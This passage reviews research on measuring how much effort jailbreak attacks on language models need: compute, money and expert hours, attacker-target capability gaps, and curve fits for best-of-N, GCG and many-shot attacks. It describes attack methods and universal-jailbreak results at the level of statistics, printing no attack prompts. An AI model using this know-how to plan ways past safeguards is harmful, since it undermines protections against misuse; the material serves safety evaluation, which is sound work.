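Ehghaghi and colleagues measure the compute used by different kinds of attack on one scale, in FLOPs. In each trial, an attack makes up to ten attempts at a harmful request and stops as soon as a judge decides that the model has complied. For each limit on the number of attempts, the researchers record the share of requests on which the attack succeeds and the average compute it uses per request. The risk-compute curve plots this success rate against the average compute. They summarize the curve mainly by the compute to 50% risk, which is the average compute at the lowest tested limit where the attack succeeds on at least half the requests. If the attack doesn't reach 50% within ten attempts, they record this value as infinite.

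From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the 7-billion-parameter one, this measure increased twentyfold for GCG, 2.8-fold for templates, and 2.5-fold for the attack in which another language model rewrites the request. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that larger models are more resistant to GCG but hardly better protected against attacks that take little effort.

The formulas for compute per attempt make it possible to estimate how much of GCG's increase comes only from the extra compute that each forward pass takes in a model about 14 times larger. In a template attempt, the target model generates a response and an 8-billion-parameter judge reads it. A GCG attempt adds the equivalent of about 131 forward passes by the target over the request.

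The paper gives the judge's average input as roughly 2,000 tokens, but about 500 fits its reported totals much better. Reading 2,000 tokens would take 2 × 8 × 10⁹ × 2,000 FLOPs, or 32 TFLOPs (a TFLOP is 10¹² operations), while the reported total for breaking the smallest model with templates is only 8.2 TFLOPs. Reading 500 tokens would take 8 TFLOPs. The estimates in this table use 500 tokens for the judge's input and the middle of the ranges the paper gives for the other lengths.

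| | Templates | GCG |
|---|---|---|
| Compute to 50% risk, 0.5B model (TFLOPs) | 8.2 | 20.0 |
| Compute to 50% risk, 7B model (TFLOPs) | 22.8 | 399.7 |
| Increase | 2.8× | 20× |
| Estimated cost of one attempt, 0.5B model | 8 | 21 |
| Estimated cost of one attempt, 7B model | 12 | 195 |
| Increase in cost per attempt | 1.4× | 9× |
| Implied increase in number of attempts | about 2× | about 2× |

Both attacks needed about twice as many attempts against the larger model. Their total compute rose by different factors, 2.8 and 20, almost entirely because of the judge, which is the same size whatever model is under attack. The judge uses nearly all the compute in a template attempt on the smallest model, so a larger target adds little to the total for each attempt. Without the judge, the compute for each attack would rise roughly 30-fold, with a factor of 14 from model size and a factor of 2 from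 the extra attempts.

A doubling is still a gain in robustness, and it may be an underestimate because the smallest model seems to reach 50% risk on the first attempt, and the measured compute can't go below one attempt however weak the model is. From 3 to 7 billion parameters, however, the compute GCG needed to reach 50% risk rose by a factor of 2.3, while the compute per attempt rose by a factor of about 2.2, so the number of attempts needed hardly changed.

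At the end of the curve, after ten attempts, GCG's success rate falls more than that of templates from the smaller model to the larger one. Templates also still use far less compute in absolute terms, about a seventeenth of what GCG uses against the 7-billion-parameter model. But the data don't support the claim that the larger model's resistance grew seven times as much against GCG as against templates.

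FLOPs give a cleaner comparison between models of the same size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model, Tulu 3, at four stages of its training. Reaching 50% risk with templates took 9.2 TFLOPs against the base model and 52.4 after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good responses. It took 40.9 after the third stage and 25.7 after the fourth. A forward pass takes the same compute at each stage, so the last two stages must have made the model easier to break.

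Comparing models at a single risk threshold can still hide a change in their ranking. When Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a version that had extra safety training, the rewriting attack was more effective against the safety-trained version at low compute but less effective at high compute. The compute needed to reach 50% risk with templates also depended on the harm category. In the safety-trained version, it differed by a factor of about five between requests for harassment and requests for help with cybercrime.

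The target's size doesn't always determine how much compute an attacker needs. Attacks computed against the 0.5-billion-parameter model also worked on 15% of requests to an 8-billion-parameter model. More compute on the small model soon stopped raising the success rate, so the limit for this attack was how well it transferred to the larger model.

Risk-compute curves are most useful for measuring how the compute needed for a known, automated attack changes as a model or its training changes. They provide little information about the effort needed to invent a new attack.

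### Attempts and money

Attempts are the easiest unit to count, and a provider can observe and limit them. If a service bans accounts after 20 flagged requests, its operators need to know how often an attack succeeds within 20 attempts, regardless of the FLOPs each attempt uses. But attempts are a poor unit for comparing attacks, because the compute per attempt varies. By the estimates above, one GCG attempt on the 7-billion-parameter model uses about as much compute as 17 template attempts.

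Money can combine compute, access fees and labor in a single figure, so it is the natural scale for judging whether an attack is worthwhile. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimates what an attacker would have to pay to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. As of late July 2026, the estimates differed by a factor of more than 100 across the models. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for less than about $14,000 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were much cheaper to break.

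The $14,000 is a lower limit on the cost of a successful attack, since both models resisted every attack in the test. Anyone fitting a curve should treat it as "more than $14,000", just as no successes in 500 trials gives only an upper limit on the success rate. Entering it as an exact cost would make the best-defended models look weaker than the evidence shows.

Dollar figures also show that FLOPs may capture little of the attacker's cost. Ehghaghi and colleagues' GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or one to three minutes per request. At an illustrative rental price of $1 an hour, that is at most five cents per request. When an attack costs thousands of dollars, most of the money presumably goes to skilled work and many failed attempts. The drawback of a dollar scale is that the same attack gets cheaper when hardware does, so a curve that spans several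 years needs a fixed price level or a second axis in physical units.

### Expert hours

Expert time has often been the scarce resource in attacking well-defended chatbots. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes tests of two leading systems, released six months apart, in which testers looked for a universal jailbreak that would extract answers about biological misuse. Finding one for the first system took 10 minutes, because a publicly known weakness still worked. The second system took over 7 hours and required a new method, which AISI describes as about 40 times the effort.

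This improvement would not have shown up in an attack success rate based only on whether each system was broken, because AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested.

The gains were uneven. Davies puts the time needed to break a model at 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful requests, so an average over kinds of request would depend mostly on which kinds the testers included. Davies also says that models with public weights were about 15 times easier to break.

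Figures from 2026 don't show another fortyfold rise. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version. Penligent, a security vendor, writes that OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.6 reports universal cyber jailbreaks in every round of pre-release testing, some developed within hours. These results are for cyber misuse and the 7-hour figure was for biology, so they can't be combined into a trend.

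The fortyfold improvement comes from one search per system. Suppose a tester has the same chance of finding a jailbreak in each hour, however long they have already searched. Search times would then vary so much that a measured ratio of 40, from one search on each system, would give a 95% interval for the true ratio of about 1 to 1,600. The testers' report that the old weakness no longer worked on the second system is better evidence of a real difference than the ratio is. Fitting a scaling curve would require several independent teams to test each system.

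Expert hours also depend on the experts' skill, and a novice would need far longer. AISI's team gets better with practice, which makes newer systems look weaker than they would to a team whose skills hadn't changed. In February 2026, AISI introduced a technique that automatically generates universal jailbreaks, even against the best-defended systems. Where such a tool works, attacker effort could again be measured in compute instead of human hours.

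The biggest gap in building a common scale is data on defender effort. Developers don't publish how many hours or dollars they spend on safeguards, and OpenAI describes the compute for its automated attacker only by comparison with its other training runs. AISI can report that a safeguard raised the attacker's time from 10 minutes to 7 hours, but nobody outside the company can say how much effort the safeguard took. Expert hours are best for measuring how much a safeguard delays a skilled attacker. Fitting a line that relates attacker effort to defender effort requires measurements of both, and so far only the FLOP studies have them.

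### The capability gap

The last scale measures the attacker's capability instead of the resources it uses. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, used language models as attackers and tested how success depends on the difference in capability between attacker and target. They removed the tendency to refuse from 22 open models so they would act as attackers, and tested them against 29 targets, for more than 600 pairs. The attackers used up to four methods that imitate human testers, with at most 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each pair, the analysis uses the method with the highest success rate.

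As a measure of capability, the researchers use the score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test that covers subjects from law to physics. The capability gap is the logit of the attacker's score minus the logit of the target's, here with natural logarithms. If the attacker scores 60% and the target 80%, the gap is 0.41 − 1.39 = −0.98. For each target, they then fit a straight line to the logit of attack success:

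logit(attack success) = k × gap + b

The slope k determines how quickly the success rate rises with the attacker's advantage, and b sets the success rate when attacker and defender are equally capable. Panfilov and colleagues report a median line with k = 1.73 and b = −0.79. It predicts a 31% success rate when they are equal, 72% when the attacker's advantage is +1 and 7% when it is −1.

An attacker's average success rate rose almost linearly with its test score, and the trend held on a second set of harmful requests. Success correlated more closely with scores in social sciences such as psychology than in science and engineering, perhaps because persuasion matters more in these attacks than technical knowledge. The strongest attack method shifted the curve, so that attackers could succeed across a larger gap.

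The paper's 27 fits for individual targets vary widely, with slopes from 0.92 to 2.31 and intercepts from −4.15 to 2.98. When the attacker and target are equally capable, these intercepts correspond to success rates from 1.6% to 95%. The researchers exclude the four most robust targets, all early models in Meta's Llama family, from the median line as outliers. Without them, the range is still 18% to 95%. The capability gap explains between 41% and 81% of the variance, depending on the target. Apart from one of the Llama outliers, the worst fits are for closed reasoning models such as o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are the most similar to the models a forecast would cover.

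The median line is hard to reconcile with these fits. Of the 27 intercepts, 19 are positive, and without the four outliers their median is 1.23, whereas Panfilov and colleagues use −0.79. The listed fits draw on fewer attack methods, but that should lower the intercepts.

The difference affects the paper's best-known prediction, that human testers will become less effective as models surpass them. The researchers represent a human as a score of 89.8%. Against a target that scores 95%, their median line predicts 11% success. A line using the medians of the listed fits (slope 1.45, intercept 1.23) predicts 53%.

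The forecast also depends on how one defines the gap. Panfilov and colleagues compared four definitions, and the logarithm of the ratio of the two scores fitted slightly better than the difference in logits, explaining 66% of the variance on average compared with 64%. They chose the logit because they expect it to work better near the top of the scale, which is where the two forecasts diverge. As a target's score approaches 100%, the logit gap to a human at 89.8% grows without limit, and predicted success falls to zero. The log-ratio gap can never exceed 0.11, which is tiny compared with the gaps in the study, so predicted human success would hardly fall. No attacker in the study scored above 62%, so the data can't show which forecast is right.

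AISI's results give another reason to doubt the target's side of the gap. In data from a public competition to attack AI agents, a model's general capability explained less than 10% of the variation in robustness. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort developers put into safeguards. That explanation fits the wide range of intercepts and the unusual robustness of the early Llama models, which had heavy safety training. Panfilov and colleagues would have preferred to measure safety training directly, but developers rarely disclose how much compute they use for it.

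Each fitted line holds the target fixed and varies only the attacker, so the capability gap is a good scale for estimating how vulnerable an existing model will become as better attackers appear. With a slope of 1.73, replacing an attacker that scores 60% with one that scores 80% would raise a success rate of 10% to about 38%. The forecast about human testers instead holds the attacker fixed and varies the target, so it compares models whose safety training differs in ways the test score doesn't capture.

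## Choosing a curve for attack success against attack effort

Researchers can only test an attack up to some level of effort, so they need a curve to estimate how often an attacker who put in more effort would succeed. Several formulas fit the same measurements about equally well, but their predictions for higher levels of effort differ, sometimes enormously.

### A straight line on the logit scale

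Howe and colleagues plot the logit of attack success against the logarithm of attack compute and fit a straight line. If S is the success rate and C the attack compute, the line with slope m and intercept t is

log(S/(1−S)) = m·log C + t

with logarithms in base ten. Taking ten to the power of each side gives the odds of success, meaning the ratio of successes to failures:

S/(1−S) = 10ᵗ·Cᵐ

The odds therefore follow a power law in compute. With an illustrative slope of 0.5, a hundred times as much compute multiplies the odds by ten, which takes a success rate of 1% to 9%, or one of 50% to 91%. Solving for S gives

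S = 10ᵗCᵐ / (1 + 10ᵗCᵐ)

When 10ᵗCᵐ is far below 1, the denominator is almost 1, so S ≈ 10ᵗCᵐ and the success rate of a weak attack rises as a power law with exponent m. When 10ᵗCᵐ is far above 1, the failure rate 1−S = 1/(1 + 10ᵗCᵐ) is approximately 10⁻ᵗC⁻ᵐ, so the failure rate of a strong attack falls as a power law with exponent −m.

The slope m can be compared between models even where the choice of unit distorts the intercept t. If every iteration of an attack takes the same compute, switching from FLOPs to iterations or to a fraction of pretraining compute multiplies C by a constant, which changes t but not m.

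The formula also requires the same exponent to describe both ends of the curve and success to approach 100% eventually, so an attack that levels off below 100% can't follow it for long. *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models* instead fits a saturating exponential to the results of four types of attack. In its usual form, S = L·(1 − e^(−C/C₀)), success S starts out proportional to compute C and then levels off at L, with the remaining gap shrinking exponentially. Two people who fit these two formulas to the same data could disagree about whether more compute helps the attacker at all.

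In the slopes that Howe and colleagues measured on models without adversarial training, the effect of model size depends on the attack and the task. With GCG, larger Pythia models generally had smaller slopes on Spam, IMDB, Helpful and Harmless, so extra compute helped the attacker less. On PasswordMatch and WordLength, size had little effect on the GCG slope. With random tokens, the slope typically fell with size on PasswordMatch but rose on WordLength. With BEAST, it rose with size on Spam.

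Some of this may come from fitting a straight line to points that follow a curve. For Qwen2.5 on Harmless, the researchers warn that the fits "can be deceiving", because the larger models appeared more robust as attack compute increased, yet the fitted slopes grew with model size. At the same compute, a more robust model sits lower on the curve, so if the true curve bends, a line through that model's points can have a different slope simply because of where they fall on the curve.

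The logit line has a simple interpretation, though nothing in the theory of these attacks requires it. Suppose each test case has a breaking point, the compute at which the attack first succeeds. The curve at compute C is then the share of cases whose breaking point is below C, and a straight logit line means the logarithms of the breaking points have a logistic distribution, which looks like a normal bell curve with heavier tails. When an attack consists of many independent attempts, researchers can measure how much the cases differ and derive the curve from that.

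### Why repeated attempts give a power law

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, sent random variations of 159 harmful requests to the leading chatbots of the time, with up to 10,000 attempts at each request. Their power law for the success rate after N attempts is

−ln S = a·N⁻ᵇ

When the attack success rate S is close to 1, −ln S is nearly equal to the share of requests that remain unbroken, so that share falls as a power law in attack effort. The formula was tested on models that are now old, but it is still the usual starting point.

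This result is odd because no single request behaves this way. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1−p)ᴺ, which falls exponentially with N. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues checked this on the same data in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* and found that the failure rate for each request did fall exponentially, while the average over requests fell much more slowly.

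Some requests are much harder to break than others, so the attacker breaks the easy ones early and the hard ones make up a growing share of what is left. For illustration, suppose two sets of requests both have an average success rate of 10% on the first attempt. In one set, every request has the same success probability per attempt, p = 10%. In the other, p follows a Beta(1,9) distribution, whose density 9(1−p)⁸ puts many requests near p = 0. Averaging (1−p)ᴺ, the chance that a request survives N attempts, over this density gives an unbroken share of 9/(9+N).

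| Attempts | Unbroken if every request has p = 10% | Unbroken if p varies as Beta(1,9) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 35% | 47% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 8.3% |
| 1,000 | effectively 0 | 0.9% |

After 100 attempts, the second set has about 3,000 times as many unbroken requests as the first. Attacks on these remaining requests succeed on average 0.9% of the time per attempt, compared with 10% for the original set. Extrapolating from the average success rate on the first attempt would therefore greatly overestimate how often later attempts succeed.

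This example also gives exactly the curve that Howe and colleagues use. The success rate is N/(9+N), so the odds of success are N/9, and the logit of the success rate (the log of these odds) is a straight line in log N with slope 1.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version of this result. After N attempts, the unbroken requests are roughly those whose chance p of being broken per attempt is below 1/N. If the density of requests near p = 0 is proportional to p^(b−1), the share with p below 1/N is proportional to N⁻ᵇ, which is the power law. Under mild conditions, a power law with exponent b also requires the density to have this shape near zero. A Beta distribution with parameters α and β always has this shape, with b = α.

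The theorem explains the one clear exception in the data of Hughes and colleagues. The attack's failure rate on Llama 3 8B fell faster than any power law, and Schaeffer and colleagues point out that the attack broke this model on every request within the attempts allowed. There were therefore no very hard requests to slow the fall in the average failure rate.

The exponent also depends partly on the test set. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that such spreads of difficulty are common because people who build benchmarks deliberately include both easy and hard items. Removing the 20 hardest requests from a test set would change the measured exponent, even though the model would be the same. An exponent measured on one set of harmful requests is therefore weak evidence about the exponent on another.

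### Fitting the spread of difficulty

Since the spread determines the curve, researchers can fit the spread directly. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, assume that p follows a Beta distribution and estimate α and β from the number of successes on each request. The unbroken share after N attempts is then

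U(N) = Γ(α+β)·Γ(β+N) / [Γ(β)·Γ(α+β+N)]

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial to fractions. For large N, this is approximately a constant times N^(−α). Their best-performing forecast starts from the unbroken share that they measured after n attempts and extends it with the fitted exponent:

U(N) = U(n)·(n/N)^α

If 30% of requests are unbroken after 100 attempts and α is 0.5, for example, about 9.5% should be unbroken after 1,000. A larger α means faster progress for the attacker. (One remark in the paper has this the wrong way round, but the formulas are right.)

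*Escaping Alignment* replaces the Beta distribution with a log-normal one. Biroli borrows the idea from physics, where a particle has to cross an energy barrier to get from one stable state to another. Each request has a barrier E = −ln p, and the barriers follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The full model has five parameters because it also describes how the temperature setting and repeated responses to the same variation affect success. With one response per variation, only μ and σ matter, and the unbroken share is the average over requests of

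exp(−N·e^(−E))

For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Biroli estimates μ = 4.40 and σ = 1.76. The typical request therefore has a success rate of about 1.2% per attempt, and about two-thirds of requests have rates between 0.2% and 7%.

The two distributions differ most in how many extremely hard requests they contain. Each time a small threshold for p is lowered tenfold, the share of requests below it falls by a fixed factor under a Beta distribution, but by an increasingly large factor under a log-normal, because the tail of a bell curve gets steeper. The attacker therefore meets fewer nearly unbreakable requests under a log-normal, and progress speeds up relative to a power law. For very large N, the exponent is roughly (ln N − μ)/σ², so it keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of attempts instead of staying constant.

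### How much the choice matters

Hughes and colleagues broke Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. All four formulas have two adjustable numbers, so each can fit both points exactly. The next table shows the resulting predictions. The logit line uses attempts in place of compute.

| Curve through both points | Success after 1,000 attempts | Attempts needed for 99% success |
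|---|---|---|
| Log-normal spread | 61% | 12 million |
| Logit line | 61% | 120 million |
| Power law in −ln S | 62% | 1 billion |
| Beta spread | 64% | 14 billion |

The curves differ by three percentage points between the two measurements, too little to distinguish them with 159 requests, but by a factor of more than 1,000 outside that range. A good fit within the measured range is therefore almost no evidence about which curve to extrapolate. Researchers have to fit each curve to the early attempts and compare its forecasts with the results of later attempts.

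### How the forecasts have done

Hughes and colleagues fitted their power law to the first 1,000 attempts and used it to forecast the final success rate. The average error was 4.4 percentage points for text after 10,000 attempts, and 6.3 points for images and 2.5 points for audio after 7,200 attempts. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates. For some models, including GPT-4o, the plotted line curved slightly downward, which means the attacker did better than a power law would predict.

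For two other models, the curve flattened instead, but this was an artifact of stopping each run as soon as the judge reported a success. When people later decided that the response wasn't harmful, the request counted as unbroken, even though further attempts might have broken it.

Feng and colleagues forecast attack success after 1,000 attempts from only 100. Across 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, their average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a naive baseline. Most methods would beat that baseline, because it treats each request's observed success rate as exact and so predicts that attacks on a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. They also fitted the power law of Hughes and colleagues directly to the first attempts. This was less accurate than their own forecast, but the gap was much smaller than the gap between their forecast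 and the baseline.

The remaining errors were mostly underestimates, with the Beta forecast too low in 9 of the 12 combinations and too high in only 2. The largest error was a forecast of 82.5% when the true rate was 88.6%. Two separate studies with fixed exponents have thus tended to underestimate attack success, as one would expect if the exponent rises with the number of attempts.

Biroli tested this over a longer range by fitting each formula to at most 100 variations of 400 harmful requests and comparing the forecasts with a separate run of 10,000. The errors are in the base-ten logarithm of the unbroken share, so an error of 0.3 means the forecast is off by a factor of two.

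| Model and judge | Log-normal error | Beta error |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Granite | 0.09 | 0.29 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, HarmBench | 0.02 | 0.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench | 0.03 | 0.24 |

The log-normal form was more accurate on both models and with both judges, even though the judges disagree so much about individual responses. A power law fitted directly to the early part of the curve was off by 0.15 to 1.30, depending on the model and the labels. Biroli also fitted both forms to half of the requests and predicted the other half. The log-normal form again did better under every set of labels, but both forecasts were poor for the 3B model with Granite's labels, with errors of 0.46 and 0.59.

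However, Biroli fitted the log-normal using 30,000 responses per request (300 to each of the 100 variations), not 100. That is three times as many as in the run being predicted. The test is good evidence about the shape of the curve, but it doesn't show that a small sample can forecast the result of a larger one. Feng and colleagues tested that, over a shorter range.

The exponents that Biroli measured for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct show the drift directly.

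| Attempts | Measured exponent, HarmBench | Log-normal prediction, HarmBench | Measured exponent, Granite |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.33 |
| 100 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.49 |
| 300 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.63 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.48 | 0.74 |
| 3,000 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.89 |

Each of these columns would level off if the exponent were fixed, and none does. The log-normal prediction is very close with the HarmBench labels but seems to overshoot with the Granite labels. Putting Biroli's fitted values for Granite into the formula gives an exponent of about 1.2 at 3,000 attempts, while the measured exponent was 0.89. The Granite results therefore fall between a fixed exponent and the log-normal drift.

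A second set of 200 requests gave a similar ranking under Granite, with errors of 0.11 for the log-normal form, 0.19 for the Beta form and 0.78 for the power law. Under stricter labels, between 86 and 135 of the 200 requests never broke, and every form was accurate to within 0.04. When an attack makes so little progress, the data can't be used to choose between the forms.

For repeated independent attempts, the log-normal form currently has the best record, but the extrapolation test covers only two small models from one family. It also doesn't apply to attacks such as GCG, in which each step builds on the one before. For those, the logit line is still a reasonable description, but it hasn't had a comparable test.

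### Does the power law turn into an exponential?

Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, describe a different departure from the power law. When they sampled responses to plain harmful requests, the unbroken share fell as a power law. When they added text designed to weaken the model's refusals, it could fall much faster. Their formula covers both cases:

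U(N) ≈ A·N⁻ᵇ·e^(−hN)

The number h depends on the hardest requests. If some requests are almost perfectly safe, h is zero and only the power law remains. If each attempt has, say, a 1% chance of success even on the hardest request, h is about 0.01. The exponential factor is then 0.37 after 100 attempts and 0.00004 after 1,000, so it soon matters far more than the power law.

Halder and colleagues think that a strong attack on a weakly protected model removes all the nearly safe requests. In their experiments, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct departed from the power law under attack, while a stronger model that they list as GPT-Turbo-4.5 stayed close to it. If they are right, a defender could watch for h rising above zero as a sign that no request is safe from a persistent attacker.

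Biroli argues that the change can instead come from the test set being finite. Once the attacker has probably broken every request but the hardest, the average failure rate depends on that one alone, and the failure rate on a single request always falls exponentially with the number of attempts. With the Beta(1,9) spread from the earlier example, the hardest of 400 requests has a success rate of about 1 in 3,600 per attempt, so the curve would turn exponential at around 3,600 attempts. With 4,000 requests, it would do so at around 36,000 attempts, even though the model would be equally robust.

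If the attack has really eliminated the nearly safe requests, the change should stay at about the same N as researchers add requests. If the change instead comes from the size of the test set, it should move to larger N. Biroli drew random subsets of different sizes from the 400 requests, and the change moved to larger N as the subsets grew.

The choice of judge can also change where the curve turns exponential. For Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, this happened after about 100 attempts with Granite's labels, but with HarmBench's labels the log-normal fit puts it at about 20,000 attempts. Granite's false alarms on the hardest requests would be enough to produce an exponential decline.

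This is a strong argument against reading an exponential change as a property of the model, but it doesn't refute Halder and colleagues. Biroli's attack adds random noise to the input, while theirs uses optimized text, which may well have the effect they suggest. Repeating the subset test on their data would help settle the question. Until then, it is safer to stop extrapolating where one or two requests account for most of the unbroken share.

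### Whether training changes the intercept or the exponent

A defender would like to know whether safety training changes a, which sets the intercept, or the exponent b in −ln S = a·N⁻ᵇ. Suppose training doubles a and leaves b at 0.3. The attacker then needs about ten times as many attempts to reach any given success rate, high or low, because 2^(1/0.3) ≈ 10. If training instead halves b and leaves a unchanged, the attacker needs the square of the earlier number of attempts, so 10 becomes 100 and 1,000 becomes a million. In this case, the factor by which attempts increase is larger for higher target success rates.

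In *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (2024), Anil, Durmus and colleagues found that the effectiveness of filling a long prompt with examples of bad behavior followed a power law in the number of examples. Safety training mostly changed the intercept and had much less effect on the exponent, so an attacker with room for enough examples could offset the effect of the training.

Later work offers only indirect evidence on this. Hughes and colleagues found similar exponents but very different intercepts for many models, which fits the same pattern. However, they compared models from different developers, not one model before and after training. Feng and colleagues write that the exponent varies substantially with the attack, the model and the judge. The two findings are compatible if much of that variation comes from the attack and the judge, which Hughes and colleagues mostly held fixed.

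Biroli's fits include one model, Qwen2.5-7B, before and after the training that turned it into a chatbot. The success rate on a typical request fell from 49% to 1.2% per attempt, and the spread of difficulty, σ, rose from 0.32 to 1.76. In the log-normal form, the exponent grows with ln N at a rate inversely proportional to σ², so its growth became about 30 times slower. On this reading, training changed both the attacker's initial success rate and how quickly it improves with more attempts.

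That is better news for defenders than the 2024 result, but it comes from one pair of models and a judge with many false alarms. It also compares a model that has almost no resistance with a finished chatbot, so it can't show what further adversarial training would do.

As Biroli notes, a wider spread of barriers makes some requests very hard to break and leaves others easy, so for the same average barrier, a model with a wide spread does worse against a few attempts and better against a great many. A provider that bans accounts after 20 flagged requests would therefore prefer a narrow spread, while the developer of a model with public weights, who can't limit attempts, might prefer a wide one.

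Adversarial training could also shift the logit line, flatten it, or both. On Spam, Howe and colleagues measured a drop in attack success from about 50% to under 10% after adversarial training, which divides the odds by at least nine. If training only shifted the line, an attacker would need at least nine times the compute to get back to 50% at a slope of 1, or at least 81 times at a slope of 0.5. If training also flattened the line, the attacker would need more than that, and this multiple would grow at higher success rates.

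## Choosing a curve for attack success against model size and defense compute

Researchers can make thousands of attack attempts on one model, so they have plenty of data for fitting a curve in attack effort. A curve in model size needs another trained model for every point, and Canale notes that most published comparisons cover only two to five sizes. With so little data, the forecast can depend mostly on which formula the researcher picks.

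### Five candidate formulas

In this table, S is the attack success rate, x is either model size or defense compute, and the other letters are constants to fit.

| Form | Formula | Limit of S as x grows | Constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | S = a·x⁻ᵇ | 0 | 2 |
| Logit line | S/(1−S) = a·x⁻ᵇ | 0 | 2 |
| Power law plus a constant | S = c + a·x⁻ᵇ | c | 3 |
| Sigmoid between two levels | S = c + (u−c)/(1 + (x/d)ᵇ) | c | 4 |
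| Power law with one break | S = c + a·x⁻ᵇ·(1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−g·f) | c, if the last segment slopes down | 6 |

The power law and the logit line are almost identical at low success rates, but at small x only the power law can exceed 100%. The sigmoid levels off near u with little defense and near c with a lot.

The last formula, from *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), joins power laws with different exponents. Once c is subtracted, the slope on logarithmic axes is −b well below x = d and −(b+g) well above it, and f sets how gradually the slope changes. Each further break adds three constants.

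The other four formulas are special cases of this one. Setting g = 0 removes the break and leaves a power law plus a constant. Setting b = 0 and g = 1/f gives the sigmoid, which becomes the logit line when c = 0 and u = 1. Choosing a curve therefore means choosing which constants to fix in advance. The power law and the logit line fix c at zero, so they cannot show a floor, whatever the data.

Suppose a developer measures attack success of 30%, 15% and 8% after 1, 10 and 100 units of defense compute (illustrative numbers). Four of the forms fit all three measurements to within one percentage point, which is less than the sampling error with 500 test cases, but their forecasts are very different.

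| Form | Forecast at 100,000 units | Forecast at 100 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Power law | 1.1% | 0.15% |
| Logit line | 0.8% | 0.07% |
| Power law plus a constant | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Sigmoid with u = 100% | 3.8% | 3.6% |

At 100 million units, the highest forecast is about 50 times the lowest. A developer who used the logit line would conclude that attack success keeps falling toward zero, but that is an assumption built into the formula.

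Even when c is allowed to vary, the result still depends on the choice of curve. Fitting either of the last two forms gives a floor, but one estimate is twice the other, and the points are also compatible with no floor at all. The sigmoid has to bend near 100% as well as near c, so the assumed behavior of undefended models affects the estimate of the floor.

### How well the broken power law predicts

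Caballero and colleagues compared their formula, a broken power law, with four simpler ones by fitting each to results from smaller training sets and predicting the results for larger ones. The broken power law made the best prediction on 69% of 72 image-classification tasks and 75% of 20 language tasks. A power law plus a constant was best on only 4% of the image tasks and 5% of the language tasks.

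This is good evidence that real scaling curves often bend in ways that simple formulas don't fit. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the horizontal axis in these tests was the amount of training data and the paper's one example of adversarial robustness concerns image classifiers.

The formula also needs more points than robustness studies usually have. Caballero and colleagues found that results vary more between training runs when model size is on the horizontal axis. Seven sizes were enough to predict an eighth on some language tasks, but many other tasks would have needed considerably more.

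No formula can predict a sharp break that lies beyond the data. When Caballero and colleagues trained small models to add four-digit numbers, the error began to fall much faster at around 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only if the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples. Even in a simulation without noise, they needed points from 415 upward. If larger models start to handle attacks in a new way, measurements on smaller models may not reveal the change.

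### Attack success during adversarial training

Howe and colleagues fitted their logit lines only against attack compute. They plotted attack success against model size and adversarial training without a fitted formula, so they describe these curves by how the plots look. For example, they write that when they tested GCG-trained models with BEAST, the improvement did not appear to plateau in the range they studied.

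The curves over adversarial-training rounds are much smoother than those over model size, presumably because each curve follows a single model. Each round continues training from the previous one, so anything unusual about that model affects all its points in the same way. The shape is easier to see as a result, but 60 rounds provide far less evidence than 60 independently trained models would.

Canale's reanalysis gives some information about how size and defense compute combine. The defense compute needed on Spam grew as the 0.58 power of model size for a target of 5% attack success, the 0.60 power for 10%, and the 0.47 power for 20%. If these exponents are really equal, models of all sizes follow one curve, shifted to the right for larger models:

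S = G(D / N^0.6)

where D is defense compute, N is model size and G is some decreasing function. The exponents tell us how far the curve shifts. They leave open which of the five formulas describes G.

A different way to combine the two comes from Caballero, Jaini and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Neural Scaling Laws*, which extends the broken power law to several inputs. Near the best achievable performance, their formula becomes a sum with one term per input. Applied to robustness, this would be

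S = c + a₁·N^(−b₁) + a₂·D^(−b₂)

With N fixed, adversarial training can remove only the last term, so attack success levels off at a value that depends on model size, even if c is zero. For example, if c = 0, b₁ = 0.3, and attack success levels off at 4% for a model with 1 billion parameters, it would level off at 2% for one with 10 billion. In the shifted-curve formula, however, a small model with enough adversarial training can match a large one.

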